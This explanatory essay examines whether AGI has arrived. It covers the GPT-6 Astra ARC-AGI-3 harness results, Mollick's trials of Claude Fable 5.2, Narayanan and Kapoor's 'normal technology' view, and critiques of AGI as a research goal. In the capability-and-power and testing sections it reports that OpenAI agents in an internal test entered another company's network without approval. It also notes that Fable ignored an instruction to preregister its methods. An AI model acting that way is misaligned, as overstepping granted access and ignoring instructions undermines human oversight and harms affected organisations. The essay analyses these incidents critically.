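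No machine could meet this condition, because every machine's behaviour has some mechanism behind it. If neuroscientists explained the brain completely, humans would fail it too, unless they were exempt by definition. We can also know that engineers trained a model to predict text and still know little about how it solves a particular equation. Leon Bergen, the linguist among the four who wrote the commentary, told Johnson that nobody has a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged. Vannacci is right that we know more about the origin of language models than the comparison with a colleague suggests, but it doesn't follow that they lack intelligence.

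In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus say that people who claim general intelligence has already arrived confuse high benchmark scores, which developers can often game, with flexibility in the real world. Researchers can test this objection by giving models tasks that their developers did not prepare them for.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 made the question more pressing. Greg Brockman ended the launch briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", but Axios reports that he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He had been just as vague in an interview recorded before the launch, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, where he called AGI "blurry" and said that OpenAI had once expected everyone to recognise the moment it arrived,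 but that it "hasn't played out like that at all".

Huang said flatly that AGI had arrived. In the same post he promised 400,000 more GPUs, the chips that Nvidia sells to AI companies, according to TNW's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). He had already declared AGI in March on Lex Fridman's podcast, after Fridman asked when an AI would be able to start a technology company and make it worth $1 billion. Huang said it already could, and added that Fridman hadn't said the company must stay that valuable. Fortune (2026) notes that few AI researchers accept this as a definition of AGI. Huang did not mention it in September, and the analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that Astra's ability to build such a company is hypothetical until somebody sees it happen.

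Neither Brockman nor Huang stated a test, so other people judged Astra by existing ones. The most striking results came from ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games in which players have to work out the goal themselves. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had scored less than 1% on it earlier in 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, because ARC Prize ran it in two *harnesses*. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It shows the model each screen of the game, passes on the model's moves, and determines what the model can remember from one move to the next.

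In ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The provider adapter lets a model use memory features its developer built. For Astra, these features preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long histories. ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers.

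| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness made more difference than the reasoning effort. Astra did much better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than in the standard harness at maximum effort. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness, but Sol completed all six once it could keep its reasoning.

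Many news reports compared Astra's score of 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that these scores came from different harnesses and that TNW's own coverage had made the same mistake. In the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, which is still a very large improvement.

Which score is better evidence about AGI depends on whether "Astra" refers to the model or to OpenAI's whole system. The adapter gives Astra something like a human player's memory of what she was thinking a moment ago, while the standard harness is more like making her forget everything between moves except what she wrote down. The 99.9% score is therefore the better measure of what OpenAI's whole system can do, and the 62.7% score is better for comparing models from different companies. ARC Prize reports both, though it believes that a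 future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness.

ARC Prize also compared Astra's efficiency with that of people. It had tested about 500 members of the public and taken the median number of actions among those who completed each level. Using the adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models could complete the games. The result also counts against the view that models could succeed only by trying everything. But the count starts when the game starts, so it excludes the experience that went into Astra's training, which is part of what Chollet wants to measure.

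ARC Prize says it is "not claiming that it is AGI". It defines AGI as the ability to acquire *any* skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and the games cover only a small range of skills. The games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike most real work.

Marcus answered Huang with a different kind of test, a list of ten requirements that he had drawn up with Miles Brundage, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024. The two had agreed that meeting eight of them would be strong evidence of generality. Roytburg gives three of the requirements: laughing at the right moments in a film, mastering a new video game within hours, and writing a screenplay good enough for an Oscar. These range from something almost any adult can do to something almost none can. A system that met eight would be impressive, but failing to do so would not show that it lacks general intelligence, because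 most well-educated adults might fail too.

AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) assesses Astra against a long list of tests proposed since Turing. The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, says no test is generally accepted. Astra's results are uneven. By OpenAI's own figures, it scored 97.6% on the hardest problems in the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Some of the proposed tests have not been run on Astra. The AGI Society could cite only results from earlier GPT models for the Turing test.

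The AGI Society also warns against combining the achievements of different systems. Within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. If the proof holds up, it might count as evidence at the level Chen and colleagues call superhuman. But it came from a more capable model than Astra, which OpenAI kept for internal use. Astra only helped to formalise and check the proof, so the solution shouldn't be counted as Astra's achievement when judging whether Astra has general intelligence.

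### Claude Fable 5.2

Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, did define AGI when he judged a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In November 2026 he tried it before its release and described the results in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. He took AGI to mean an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do on a computer. By this standard he called Fable "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI", because it is still much worse than people at important parts of many tasks.

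Some of the work Mollick describes would have taken people months. He asked Fable to find and answer an open question in entrepreneurship research, and it chose to study what happens when governments change the fee for registering a company. It estimated that registrations rose by about 17% when Colorado cut its fee from $50 to $1, and fell by about 17% when the UK raised its fee from £12 to £50. Mollick thought the paper was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. It was also 182 pages long, because Fable added a new analysis in response to every criticism and never cut anything. He had told Fable to register its hypothesis and methods in advance, but it did not. No human has fully checked the results.

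Mollick also asked Fable for a business that would earn $20,000 a year and need only twenty minutes of his time each month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sellers which parks and water projects local governments are planning. It read public agendas from 201 cities and counties for the first issue. He would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had produced the plan, but he stopped before finding out whether Fable could run the business.

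Most of the failures he reports are errors of judgement. He asked Fable to turn a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941 into something fun. Fable first produced an accurate but joyless website with tests, and then a children's game about ringing bells. It fixed each problem within minutes, but only after he pointed it out.

These are one expert's impressions of tasks he chose himself, and no group of human experts did the same work for comparison. But they are more useful than a bare announcement, because Mollick says what he means by AGI and where Fable falls short of it. He also says his definition excludes physical work, dealing with other people, and most jobs, in which using a computer is only one of many tasks.

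### Whether the quarrel is verbal

The blog post *Turing cycles*, a reply to Chen and colleagues, suggests that there is no single answer to whether AI has human-level intelligence. It describes such intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so AI has it in one sense and lacks it in another. If so, people who disagree about whether AGI has arrived may only be using the term differently.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a preprint by J. E. Aguilera Briones, examines how much the claim that general intelligence has arrived depends on the definition. It takes a simplified version of the claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checks it against five families of definitions.

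| What the definition counts | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Performance on a set of tasks | AGI, if the chosen tasks are broad enough |
| Replacement of human workers | Undecided without evidence about jobs |
| Position on DeepMind's scale of levels | Not yet; the systems are "Emerging" |
| The full range of human mental abilities | Not yet; long-term memory is too weak |
| Efficiency in learning new skills | Not yet; the best competition entry solved 24% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 |

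Only the performance family of definitions could certify the claim. One author chose and grouped the definitions and did all the scoring, and he says others still need to repeat the exercise. His evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, and Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 have since weakened the reason for the last verdict, though ARC Prize still does not call Astra AGI. But the main finding does not depend much on the exact scores, because the definitions differ in how heavily they penalise a system's gaps.

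More evidence may not end a dispute like this. In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie described *essentially contested concepts*, such as democracy and art. People use these words both to describe something complex and to praise it. One person may think a country is a democracy because it holds free elections, and another may deny it because the rich decide who can stand. They can agree on every fact about the country and keep arguing, because each wants to use the word to praise the features they think matter most. "Intelligence" is similar, because it has many parts and calling something intelligent is usually a compliment.

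Gallie set further conditions, including that the people arguing recognise a shared model example. Aguilera Briones does not decide whether AGI meets them all. Human beings might serve as the example, since most people in this debate agree that humans have general intelligence. Chen and colleagues attribute that assumption to Turing, but the philosopher Kenny Easwaran is less sure of it and questions in the Daily Nous discussion whether Turing would have accepted it.

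In his 2011 paper *Verbal Disputes*, David Chalmers proposed a way to find out how much of a dispute is verbal. The people arguing stop using the disputed word and try to state their disagreement without it. If they can't, the dispute was only about the word. Chalmers uses an example from William James, in which a man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them, and people disagree about whether the man goes around the squirrel. Once they have said that he passes to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel but never from its front to its back, they have nothing left to settle.

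Applying the same method to AGI means banning the terms "AGI", "general intelligence" and "human-level", which removes part of the dispute. Chen and colleagues and Chollet can say how much skill a system has and how much experience it needed, without having to argue about whether a slow learner with great skill is intelligent. But several factual disagreements remain.

People still disagree about how reliably these systems do long tasks without supervision. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that GPT-5.6 moved his old iTunes playlists to Spotify, but only with him "babysitting it for three hours". Small differences in reliability have large effects over many steps. If mistakes are independent and never corrected, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time has only about a 37% chance of finishing 100 steps without a mistake, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the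 time has about a 90% chance. Two people who have seen a model do impressive work can therefore reasonably expect very different results from leaving it alone for a week. The results also depend on whether the model detects its own mistakes, which Fable often failed to do in Mollick's tests.

Another disagreement is about whether a system can go on learning after its training ends. Stratechery's interviewer suggested to Brockman that AGI might require a model that learns continuously. Brockman replied that whether the memory is inside the model or in notes it writes for itself is a detail, and that notes have worked surprisingly well. An employer could test whether they work well enough by giving a new employee and an AI system the same job for six months, letting the system keep notes, and comparing how much each improves. If the system improved as much as the employee, the question of whether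 it had "really" learned would be mostly about the meaning of the word. Success at ARC-AGI-3 is weak evidence that a system could improve this much, because learning a short game is very different from learning a job over months.

The two sides disagree less about physical work than they seem to. Mollick excludes it from his definition, and Chen and colleagues say that general intelligence does not require the ability to move. Neither claims that a language model can do physical tasks such as changing a hospital bed. It remains uncertain how much work depends on having a body, and how soon AI systems will be able to control robots that do it. A health ministry told that AGI has arrived would still need to know both before deciding how many nurses to train.

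Banning the word does not settle Maudlin's and Vannacci's objections either, because those objections are about how a model produces its answers. Researchers can investigate part of this by studying what happens inside the models. But if "understanding" means having conscious experience, it may be impossible to restate the question in simpler terms. Chalmers thinks some concepts are so basic that his method can't break them down, and that consciousness may be one of them.

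## The view that general intelligence is not a milestone

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think it matters very little whether AGI has arrived, although people who argue about the question usually assume that the answer matters. In May 2025 they argued that AGI is not a milestone, so a company's announcement that it had built AGI would give businesses, governments and safety researchers no reason to change their plans. *At a glance*, a list of their main essays, gives the reason: "There is no capability threshold that will lead to sudden impacts."

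Narayanan and Kapoor were writing soon after OpenAI released its o3 model, which some commentators described as AGI. They did not insist that the commentators were wrong. They thought a more competent version of o3 could meet several common definitions of AGI and still fail badly at many real tasks.

Their argument rests on a broader view they had set out a month earlier in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean that AI is like electricity or the internet, which took a long time to transform societies. They contrast this with the idea of AI as a separate species that may become superintelligent.

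### The comparison with the atomic bomb

Narayanan and Kapoor say that building a nuclear weapon was a milestone for the Manhattan Project for two reasons. Anyone could tell when the project had succeeded, because the bomb exploded. The bomb also had immediate effects, helping to bring a quick end to the Second World War and changing relations between states. They expect AGI to have neither an obvious moment of success nor immediate effects.

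Narayanan and Kapoor use "milestone" in a stricter sense than usual. They are asking whether AGI would be an event to act on when it happens. People call the first transistor, built in 1947, a milestone even though it took decades to change most people's lives. Pointing out that AGI would be a great scientific achievement therefore doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor's argument.

The reaction to GPT-6 Astra supports them on the first property. Huang and Marcus, discussing the same model, disagreed about whether AGI had arrived, whereas nobody needed a definition to see that the first nuclear test had worked. But particular abilities can be easy to observe even if AGI is not. Nobody disputes, for example, that Astra finished games that earlier models could not.

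The comparison also affects what governments do. If AGI worked like the bomb, a government would have a strong reason to get it before its rivals. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine learning conference, Narayanan (2026) rejects such a race because he thinks no single capability will produce the economic benefits. In 2025 he and Kapoor estimated that Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones, and argued that a lead of a few months matters little if the benefits take decades to arrive. But they left military uses out of that essay, and a six-month lead in finding flaws in an enemy's software could matter a great deal.

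### How quickly AI changes the economy

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between the invention of AI methods, the development of products that use them, and *diffusion*, the spread of those products into use. Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology* slides for a World Bank conference give an example from software. Researchers develop language models, companies build code editors around them, and some people start making simple apps. Much later, software may become highly personalised. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, say that the late stages often require organisations and laws to change. Air traffic control still uses technology from the mid-twentieth century, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

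A faster model speeds up only part of this process. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest is deciding what to build, then testing, delivering and maintaining it. Suppose a project takes 30 days, 10 of them for coding. If AI makes the coding ten times faster and changes nothing else, the project takes 21 days. Even if coding took no time, the project would take 20.

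Reliability is another limit. Narayanan points out that an agent with 70% accuracy might succeed every time on 70% of tasks, or might fail unpredictably on any task 30% of the time. A company could safely give the first agent the tasks it always completes, but the second agent has no such tasks. Ordinary benchmarks give both the same score. When his team compared models released over about two years, accuracy had risen dramatically, but reliability, including the ability to recognize mistakes, had risen by only five or ten percentage points. The comparison predates Astra.

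The number of people with access to AI is a poor measure of diffusion. According to Narayanan and Kapoor's guide, almost a year after OpenAI added its first reasoning models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users were using them on any given day. Surveys of businesses are more informative. In response to the same Census Bureau question, about 18% of US firms reported using AI in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026. If the share kept rising by four percentage points every eight months, it would pass 50% in early 2031. This is not a forecast, since new technologies rarely spread at a constant rate, but a rise of that size is much closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor expected than to a sudden transformation.

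The consultancy McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. Only 37% of firms reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, a share that had not risen in a year. These results fit the view that buying a tool is easier than reorganising a business around it. They would also fit if AI made firms more productive but competition led them to pass the savings on to customers, so the profit figure is weaker evidence of slow diffusion than it first appears.

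AI companies' revenue, however, suggests that AI is spreading quickly. OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025, and press reports in August 2026 put it above $40 billion. Reuters reported that month, citing one unnamed source, that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion. Businesses seldom keep paying such sums for something they do not use. The two companies' combined total of about $105 billion is still only roughly a third of one per cent of what the US economy produces in a year, which suggests that diffusion has barely begun, but three more years of tripling would take it above 9%.

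*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply published on Substack, objects to how Narayanan and Kapoor measure adoption. They compared AI with the personal computer, which spread slowly partly because it was expensive. The reply argues that social media, search engines and smartphones are better comparisons, and these spread widely within years. It adds that surveys of individual adults miss companies that build AI directly into their own systems. The revenue figures include that use, which is a reason to take them seriously.

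Even widespread adoption of AI may not affect jobs as expected. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. Ethan Zuckerman, writing in Prospect, reports that the Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55% more radiologists than it did then. A hospital that had acted on Hinton's forecast would have been short of staff. The example shows that a system's skill at reading scans is a poor guide to how many radiologists a hospital will need, though it doesn't prove that their jobs will be safe from much better models.

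### Capability and power

AGI might still be a turning point if it made AI impossible to control. Narayanan and Kapoor respond by distinguishing a system's capability, which is what it can do when someone gives it a task, from its power to change its surroundings, which depends on what people let it do. A bank could use a model to draft payments for a clerk to approve, or connect the same model to the payment system and let it send the money. The model is equally capable in both cases but has far more power in the second.

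They think Amodei's definition of powerful AI mixes the two. It includes proving unsolved theorems, which is a capability, but also ordering materials and directing experiments, which a system can do only if people give it access. They also think people can keep AI under human oversight however capable it becomes, and that companies will usually want to because unsupervised systems make expensive mistakes.

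*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that intelligence has always helped people gain power. Powerful people are not always the cleverest, but they hire clever people, such as physicists. A sufficiently capable AI could likewise hire people or use other AI systems.

In 2026, agents from several AI developers accessed outside computer systems without authorisation. OpenAI's agents did so during an internal test. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) says that no human knew of or approved their entry into another company's network, and that the models themselves kept running on OpenAI's computers.

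Some people blame poor engineering. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says in the AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test* that "very basic engineering practices" could have prevented the break-in, and that talk of rogue machines lets the company avoid responsibility. If she is right, the agents had power because people contained them poorly, as one would expect from Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction. The title of *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), also from the Foundation for American Innovation, is less reassuring. A "normal accident" is the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for an accident that complicated, tightly connected systems will sometimes produce however carefully people run them.

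The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* treats the same break-in as evidence that people are starting to lose control of AI. It grades such evidence from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (a fundamental breakdown of control). The institute had rehearsed a loss of control at an AI company in 2025 and concluded that companies' monitoring and response lagged well behind what their models could do.

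The incidents weaken the claim that people control a system's power whatever its capability, though they do not refute the distinction between the two. A model has only the access people give it until it can find security flaws, and then it also has access to anything poorly defended. Defenses therefore have to improve as models do. The commercial incentive that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on may also be weaker during internal tests, when there is no customer to complain.

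But none of this makes AGI a milestone. A company needs stronger barriers once its models can break the old ones, whether or not those models are also good at unrelated tasks such as writing novels.

Misuse is a harder case for Narayanan and Kapoor because the argument from slow diffusion does not apply to it. A criminal can use a new model on the day of its release, even if a hospital needs years to reorganise its work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point themselves in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay answers the journalist Derek Thompson, who had asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) whether AI is normal. By their account, Thompson agreed with them about jobs but thought that AI's dangers might justify stopping companies from releasing some models.

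Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such restrictions would gain little time, since models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. They would rather governments spent the time and money on *resilience*, the ability to withstand and recover from harm. For example, a government could pay experts to find flaws in the software that schools and power grids use, or improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They note that security researchers have had superhuman tools for finding software flaws for years, and that defenders benefited greatly because they had better access to their own systems than attackers did. But they accept that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk, and that testing models before release could give defenders more time to prepare. So even if someone responsible for a hospital's computers should ignore announcements of AGI, they have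 good reason to care when models become able to break into those computers.

### Why each kind of definition fails

Huang's critics wanted him to state a definition. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this would have helped, because they think every kind of definition has a serious flaw when used to predict AI's effects.

Some definitions, including the one in OpenAI's charter, define general intelligence by its impact. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that systems able to outdo people at most valuable work would matter enormously. But whether AI meets this standard depends on the world as well as on the system. An AI cannot do all of a medical researcher's job if society refuses to let it run large experiments on people, however much medical knowledge it has. The standard also changes over time, because when AI makes a task cheap, that task accounts for less of the economy's value and people turn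 to other work. AI could therefore do most of the work that was valuable in 2018 without doing most of the work that is valuable in 2040. No one could confirm that a system had met the definition until after its effects had occurred.

Other definitions depend on a system's internals, such as whether it understands causes or learns as people do. Researchers cannot easily observe these properties, so they test behaviour instead, as in the Turing test. Engineers then build systems that pass the test without having the property it was meant to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to transform the economy long before it resembles a human in every respect. That is a good reason for an economist to set internals aside, but not for someone who wants to know whether a system can suffer.

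The most common definitions of general intelligence depend on behaviour in controlled tests, but developers can improve a test score without making a system much more useful. Astra solved nearly all of ARC-AGI-3 in its best run but did far worse on AutomationBench, and an employer could not have predicted the second result from the first.

Better tests can narrow this gap. Narayanan's team gives agents long, messy tasks, such as publishing an app in Apple's store. It also gives them research problems whose solutions scientists have found but not yet published, so the agents cannot look up the answers and the scientists can judge the results. Such trials can show whether a system is able to do a job before many employers have adopted it, but not whether regulators will allow it to.

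Narayanan and Kapoor concluded in 2025 that a system can be meaningfully called AGI only in retrospect, because its effects depend on what people later do with it. In his 2026 keynote, however, Narayanan agrees with one version of the claim that AGI is already here, namely that existing models could transform the economy over a couple of decades even if they never improved. If he can say this in 2026, people do not always have to wait for a system's effects before calling it AGI. He could answer that this is a forecast that may prove wrong, but people who say that AGI has arrived could defend their claim in the same way.

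Narayanan and Kapoor have also moved partway towards narrower milestones. Their 2025 guide describes a plan for an early warning system that would detect when AI agents become capable enough to transform a particular field. They think crossing such a threshold is necessary for that transformation but not always sufficient. A law firm could use a warning about legal work without waiting for agreement on general intelligence.

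### Whether a declaration is a reason to act

Astra's abilities did not change when Brockman welcomed people to "the AGI era". A hospital deciding whether to use Astra still needed to know how often it made mistakes with patients' records, and Brockman's remark did not help with that. This is what Narayanan and Kapoor mean when they say that AGI is not actionable.

Declarations can still cause people to act. In late 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving". According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, this led to new demands for government intervention, and the congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development. But Wang also said that upcoming models could automate AI research and that people might lose control of them. Ansari could have made the same demand in response to those claims even if he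 hadn't used the word "superintelligence".

The AGI label doesn't determine the response either. The AI entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan has suggested that something like AGI may already exist, but in Mounk's interview *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, he ranks the danger of AI wiping out humanity alongside that of aliens landing tomorrow. Wang and Kaplan disagree about what AI systems are likely to do, and would still disagree if they shared a definition of AGI.

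The one clear exception is when a contract or law attaches duties to the term "AGI". A declaration that AGI has been reached can then change what someone has to do, even if the technology hasn't changed. Narayanan and Kapoor were too quick to say that such a declaration would have no implications for businesses.

### Gradual change and the need to prepare

*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor may be right that AI will spread slowly, but argues that this would not make it normal, because a slow change can still be unprecedented. Earlier machines took over some tasks and left others to people, but if AI can eventually replace human thought and robots can replace physical labour, it is unclear what work would remain. The reply calls for much more urgent work on governance and on making AI systems do what people intend.

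A slow change can need early preparation. If the sea rises by a centimetre a year, a coastal city does not become unsafe on any particular day, but it may still have to start its sea wall twenty years in advance. The absence of a milestone therefore does not mean there is nothing to do, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim that it does. Their guide says that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable, and Narayanan told his audience in July 2026 that jobs would change radically. They dispute what kind of preparation is needed. They favour measures that would help under many different futures, and they think people can keep control of AI without a scientific breakthrough.

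Narayanan and Kapoor's use of the word "normal" has made this harder to see. Zuckerman is sympathetic to their argument but worried by the word, and Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk on AI in education, objects to it as rhetoric. Narayanan and Kapoor say that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been the better title, but that it would not have made clear what they were arguing against.

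Critics also say that Narayanan and Kapoor underestimate what happens if AI takes over AI research. The writer Scott Alexander treats this as a central point of disagreement, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that systems able to build their own successors might increase the risk of people losing control. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that even with better models, people would still have to wait for things outside the laboratory, such as clinical trials that can take 10 to 15 years. They concede that their whole view is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself, and in 2025 they called for early warning of this. A warning about AGI would not be a substitute, since a system could meet most definitions of AGI without being able to improve itself.

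## The view that the term misdirects research and ethics

Narayanan and Kapoor think little depends on whether a system qualifies as AGI. Other critics think the term matters a great deal, because it influences what researchers try to build and whose needs they consider. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) make this case in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, a position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning. They use "north star" to mean a single goal that guides a whole field. They do not define AGI, because its meaning is disputed.

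Suppose a public fund can support either a robot that helps disabled people get dressed or a program that writes advertisements. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, so the fund might see the advertising program as the bigger step towards AGI, since advertising pays better than home care. The test by Hendrycks and colleagues leaves out physical skills, so the robot would not count. A fund that used either definition as its goal could choose the advertising program without asking who needed help more.

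### Six traps

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe six "traps" that stop researchers from choosing good goals. They think talk of AGI makes each trap worse, though all six also exist elsewhere in AI research.

They call the first the *illusion of consensus*. People who use the same word assume that they want the same thing, as when a news article reports progress towards AGI without saying what AGI is. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues quote the neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield, who says researchers hope to build AGI although nobody really knows what it would look like. They object when a shared word hides disagreement, and they credit Morris and colleagues with bringing the disagreement about AGI into the open. They don't object to disagreement itself, since disagreement about what privacy means has helped that idea adapt to new technology.

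*Supercharging bad science* means that vague concepts make weak research worse. One group of researchers presented a model's ability to link particular objects to a wider visual context as evidence of "imagination", without showing that it was the same ability people have. Researchers also often explore many ideas and then write as if they had set out to test the one that worked. If a team tries 20 useless changes to a model, and each has a 5% chance of looking like an improvement by luck, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will. A precise prediction made beforehand guards against this in a way that a claim to have taken "a step towards AGI" does not, because almost any result could support that claim.

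*Presuming value-neutrality* means treating a choice about values as purely technical. Their example is Legg and Hutter's formula for universal intelligence. The formula counts only how much reward an agent collects, so a program that earned its reward by defrauding pensioners would score as well as one that earned the same reward by diagnosing their illnesses. Legg and Hutter could reply that they were measuring ability rather than worth. That is a reasonable defence of the formula as a measurement, but it doesn't justify making universal intelligence the goal of a whole field.

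In a *goal lottery*, money or luck leads researchers to adopt a goal that has too little scientific or social merit. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think two examples are OpenAI's emphasis on economic value and the pursuit of top benchmark scores, which bring prestige even when they are a poor guide to real use. They are sceptical of the ARC-AGI tests for this reason, although Chollet meant the tests to encourage new approaches. They point out that researchers neglected deep learning, the method behind today's language models, for decades. Interest in it revived in the 2010s partly because the available chips happened to suit it.

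*Generality debt* takes its name from technical debt, the extra work programmers face later when they take a shortcut now. Developers build up this debt when they call a system "general" and put off deciding what it should be able to do. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight meanings of the word in machine learning. A model that handles text, pictures and sound, but only in situations like those in its training data, is general in one sense and narrow in another. Tests described as "holistic" are often collections of separate tasks, which may not include what users need.

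The last trap, *normalised exclusion*, is leaving people out of decisions about what AI research is for. According to press reports from December 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to count AGI as achieved once OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. The people whose work or schooling AGI might change had no say in that definition. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues add that reporters often repeat claims about AI replacing specialists without asking any specialists, and that few universities can afford the computing power to pursue different goals at the same scale.

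### Values inside the definitions

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, had already examined the values in definitions of AGI. They treat intelligence as a *thick concept*, one that both describes and evaluates, as "democracy" does in Gallie's account. Anyone who defines intelligence therefore has to decide which behaviour is valuable.

*Unsocial Intelligence* identifies nine choices that people make when they define AGI, including whether to require a body. Morris and colleagues leave out physical tasks, while the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed asking a machine to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Another choice is which abilities matter most. When Agüera y Arcas and Norvig wrote in 2023 that the most important parts of AGI already existed, they admitted that language models were bad at arithmetic and at sticking to facts. They therefore had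 to treat these abilities as less important than translating or writing code, and *Unsocial Intelligence* objects that they did not explain why.

A third choice is whether intelligence includes judging goals or only achieving them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a machine that is extremely good at filling the world with paperclips. It would count as intelligent under most definitions, however pointless its goal. A definition that required good judgement about goals would exclude it, and might lead researchers to build systems that can object to their instructions. Some people would welcome such a system and others would find it frightening, so the choice isn't technical.

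Even a shared scale can favour one kind of future. Morris and colleagues modelled their levels on the scale engineers use for self-driving cars. Critics of that scale say it seems neutral but encourages people to see transport as progressing towards automated cars. It has no place for a city that wants fewer cars. A scale of progress towards AGI could likewise make other uses of AI research seem like a failure to advance.

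Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart accept such choices as unavoidable in defining AGI. They object that a few technical experts make them, often without saying so, for a technology that its supporters expect to affect everyone. They argue that publishing the reasons would not be enough, because most people lack the knowledge to work out an alternative. They suggest methods such as citizens' assemblies, in which a selected group of ordinary people debates a question and advises those in power. An assembly could reasonably decide that caring for the sick matters more than proving theorems, but testers would still have to find out whether a system can do either.

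### Testing a system that has no fixed purpose

The AI ethicist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres object to AGI on safety grounds. In a 2024 paper, they say nobody can properly test "undefined systems like 'AGI'" for safety, and they urge researchers to work instead on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols.

A hospital testing software that looks for broken wrists in X-rays knows which patients and machines the software will be used with, and what counts as a mistake. It can run the software on 5,000 old X-rays and compare the results with what doctors later found. Engineers use the term "standard operating conditions" for the situations a product is meant for. A system advertised as able to learn and act in any environment has no such conditions, so testers don't know which situations to include or when they have tested enough of them.

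Testers can still check a general system for particular dangers, such as whether it can break into a computer. But a pass shows only that the testers did not find the dangers they looked for. During a test in 2026, OpenAI agents entered another company's network without human approval.

Some general-purpose products can be tested, though. A steelmaker can certify a beam without knowing which building it will hold up, because engineers know the few properties that matter. Nobody has a comparable list for language models, and a fault that is harmless in a tool for drafting contracts could be fatal on a crisis line. Gebru and Torres are therefore right that anyone who claims a system is safe has to specify its use, but their argument does not show that tests of a general system are useless.

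Gebru and Torres also trace the pursuit of AGI to a group of ideologies that they call TESCREAL, and to twentieth-century eugenics. In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan doubts that the label is informative. The argument about testing doesn't depend on this history, since a system with no defined use is equally hard to test whatever its developers believe.

### What researchers could aim for instead

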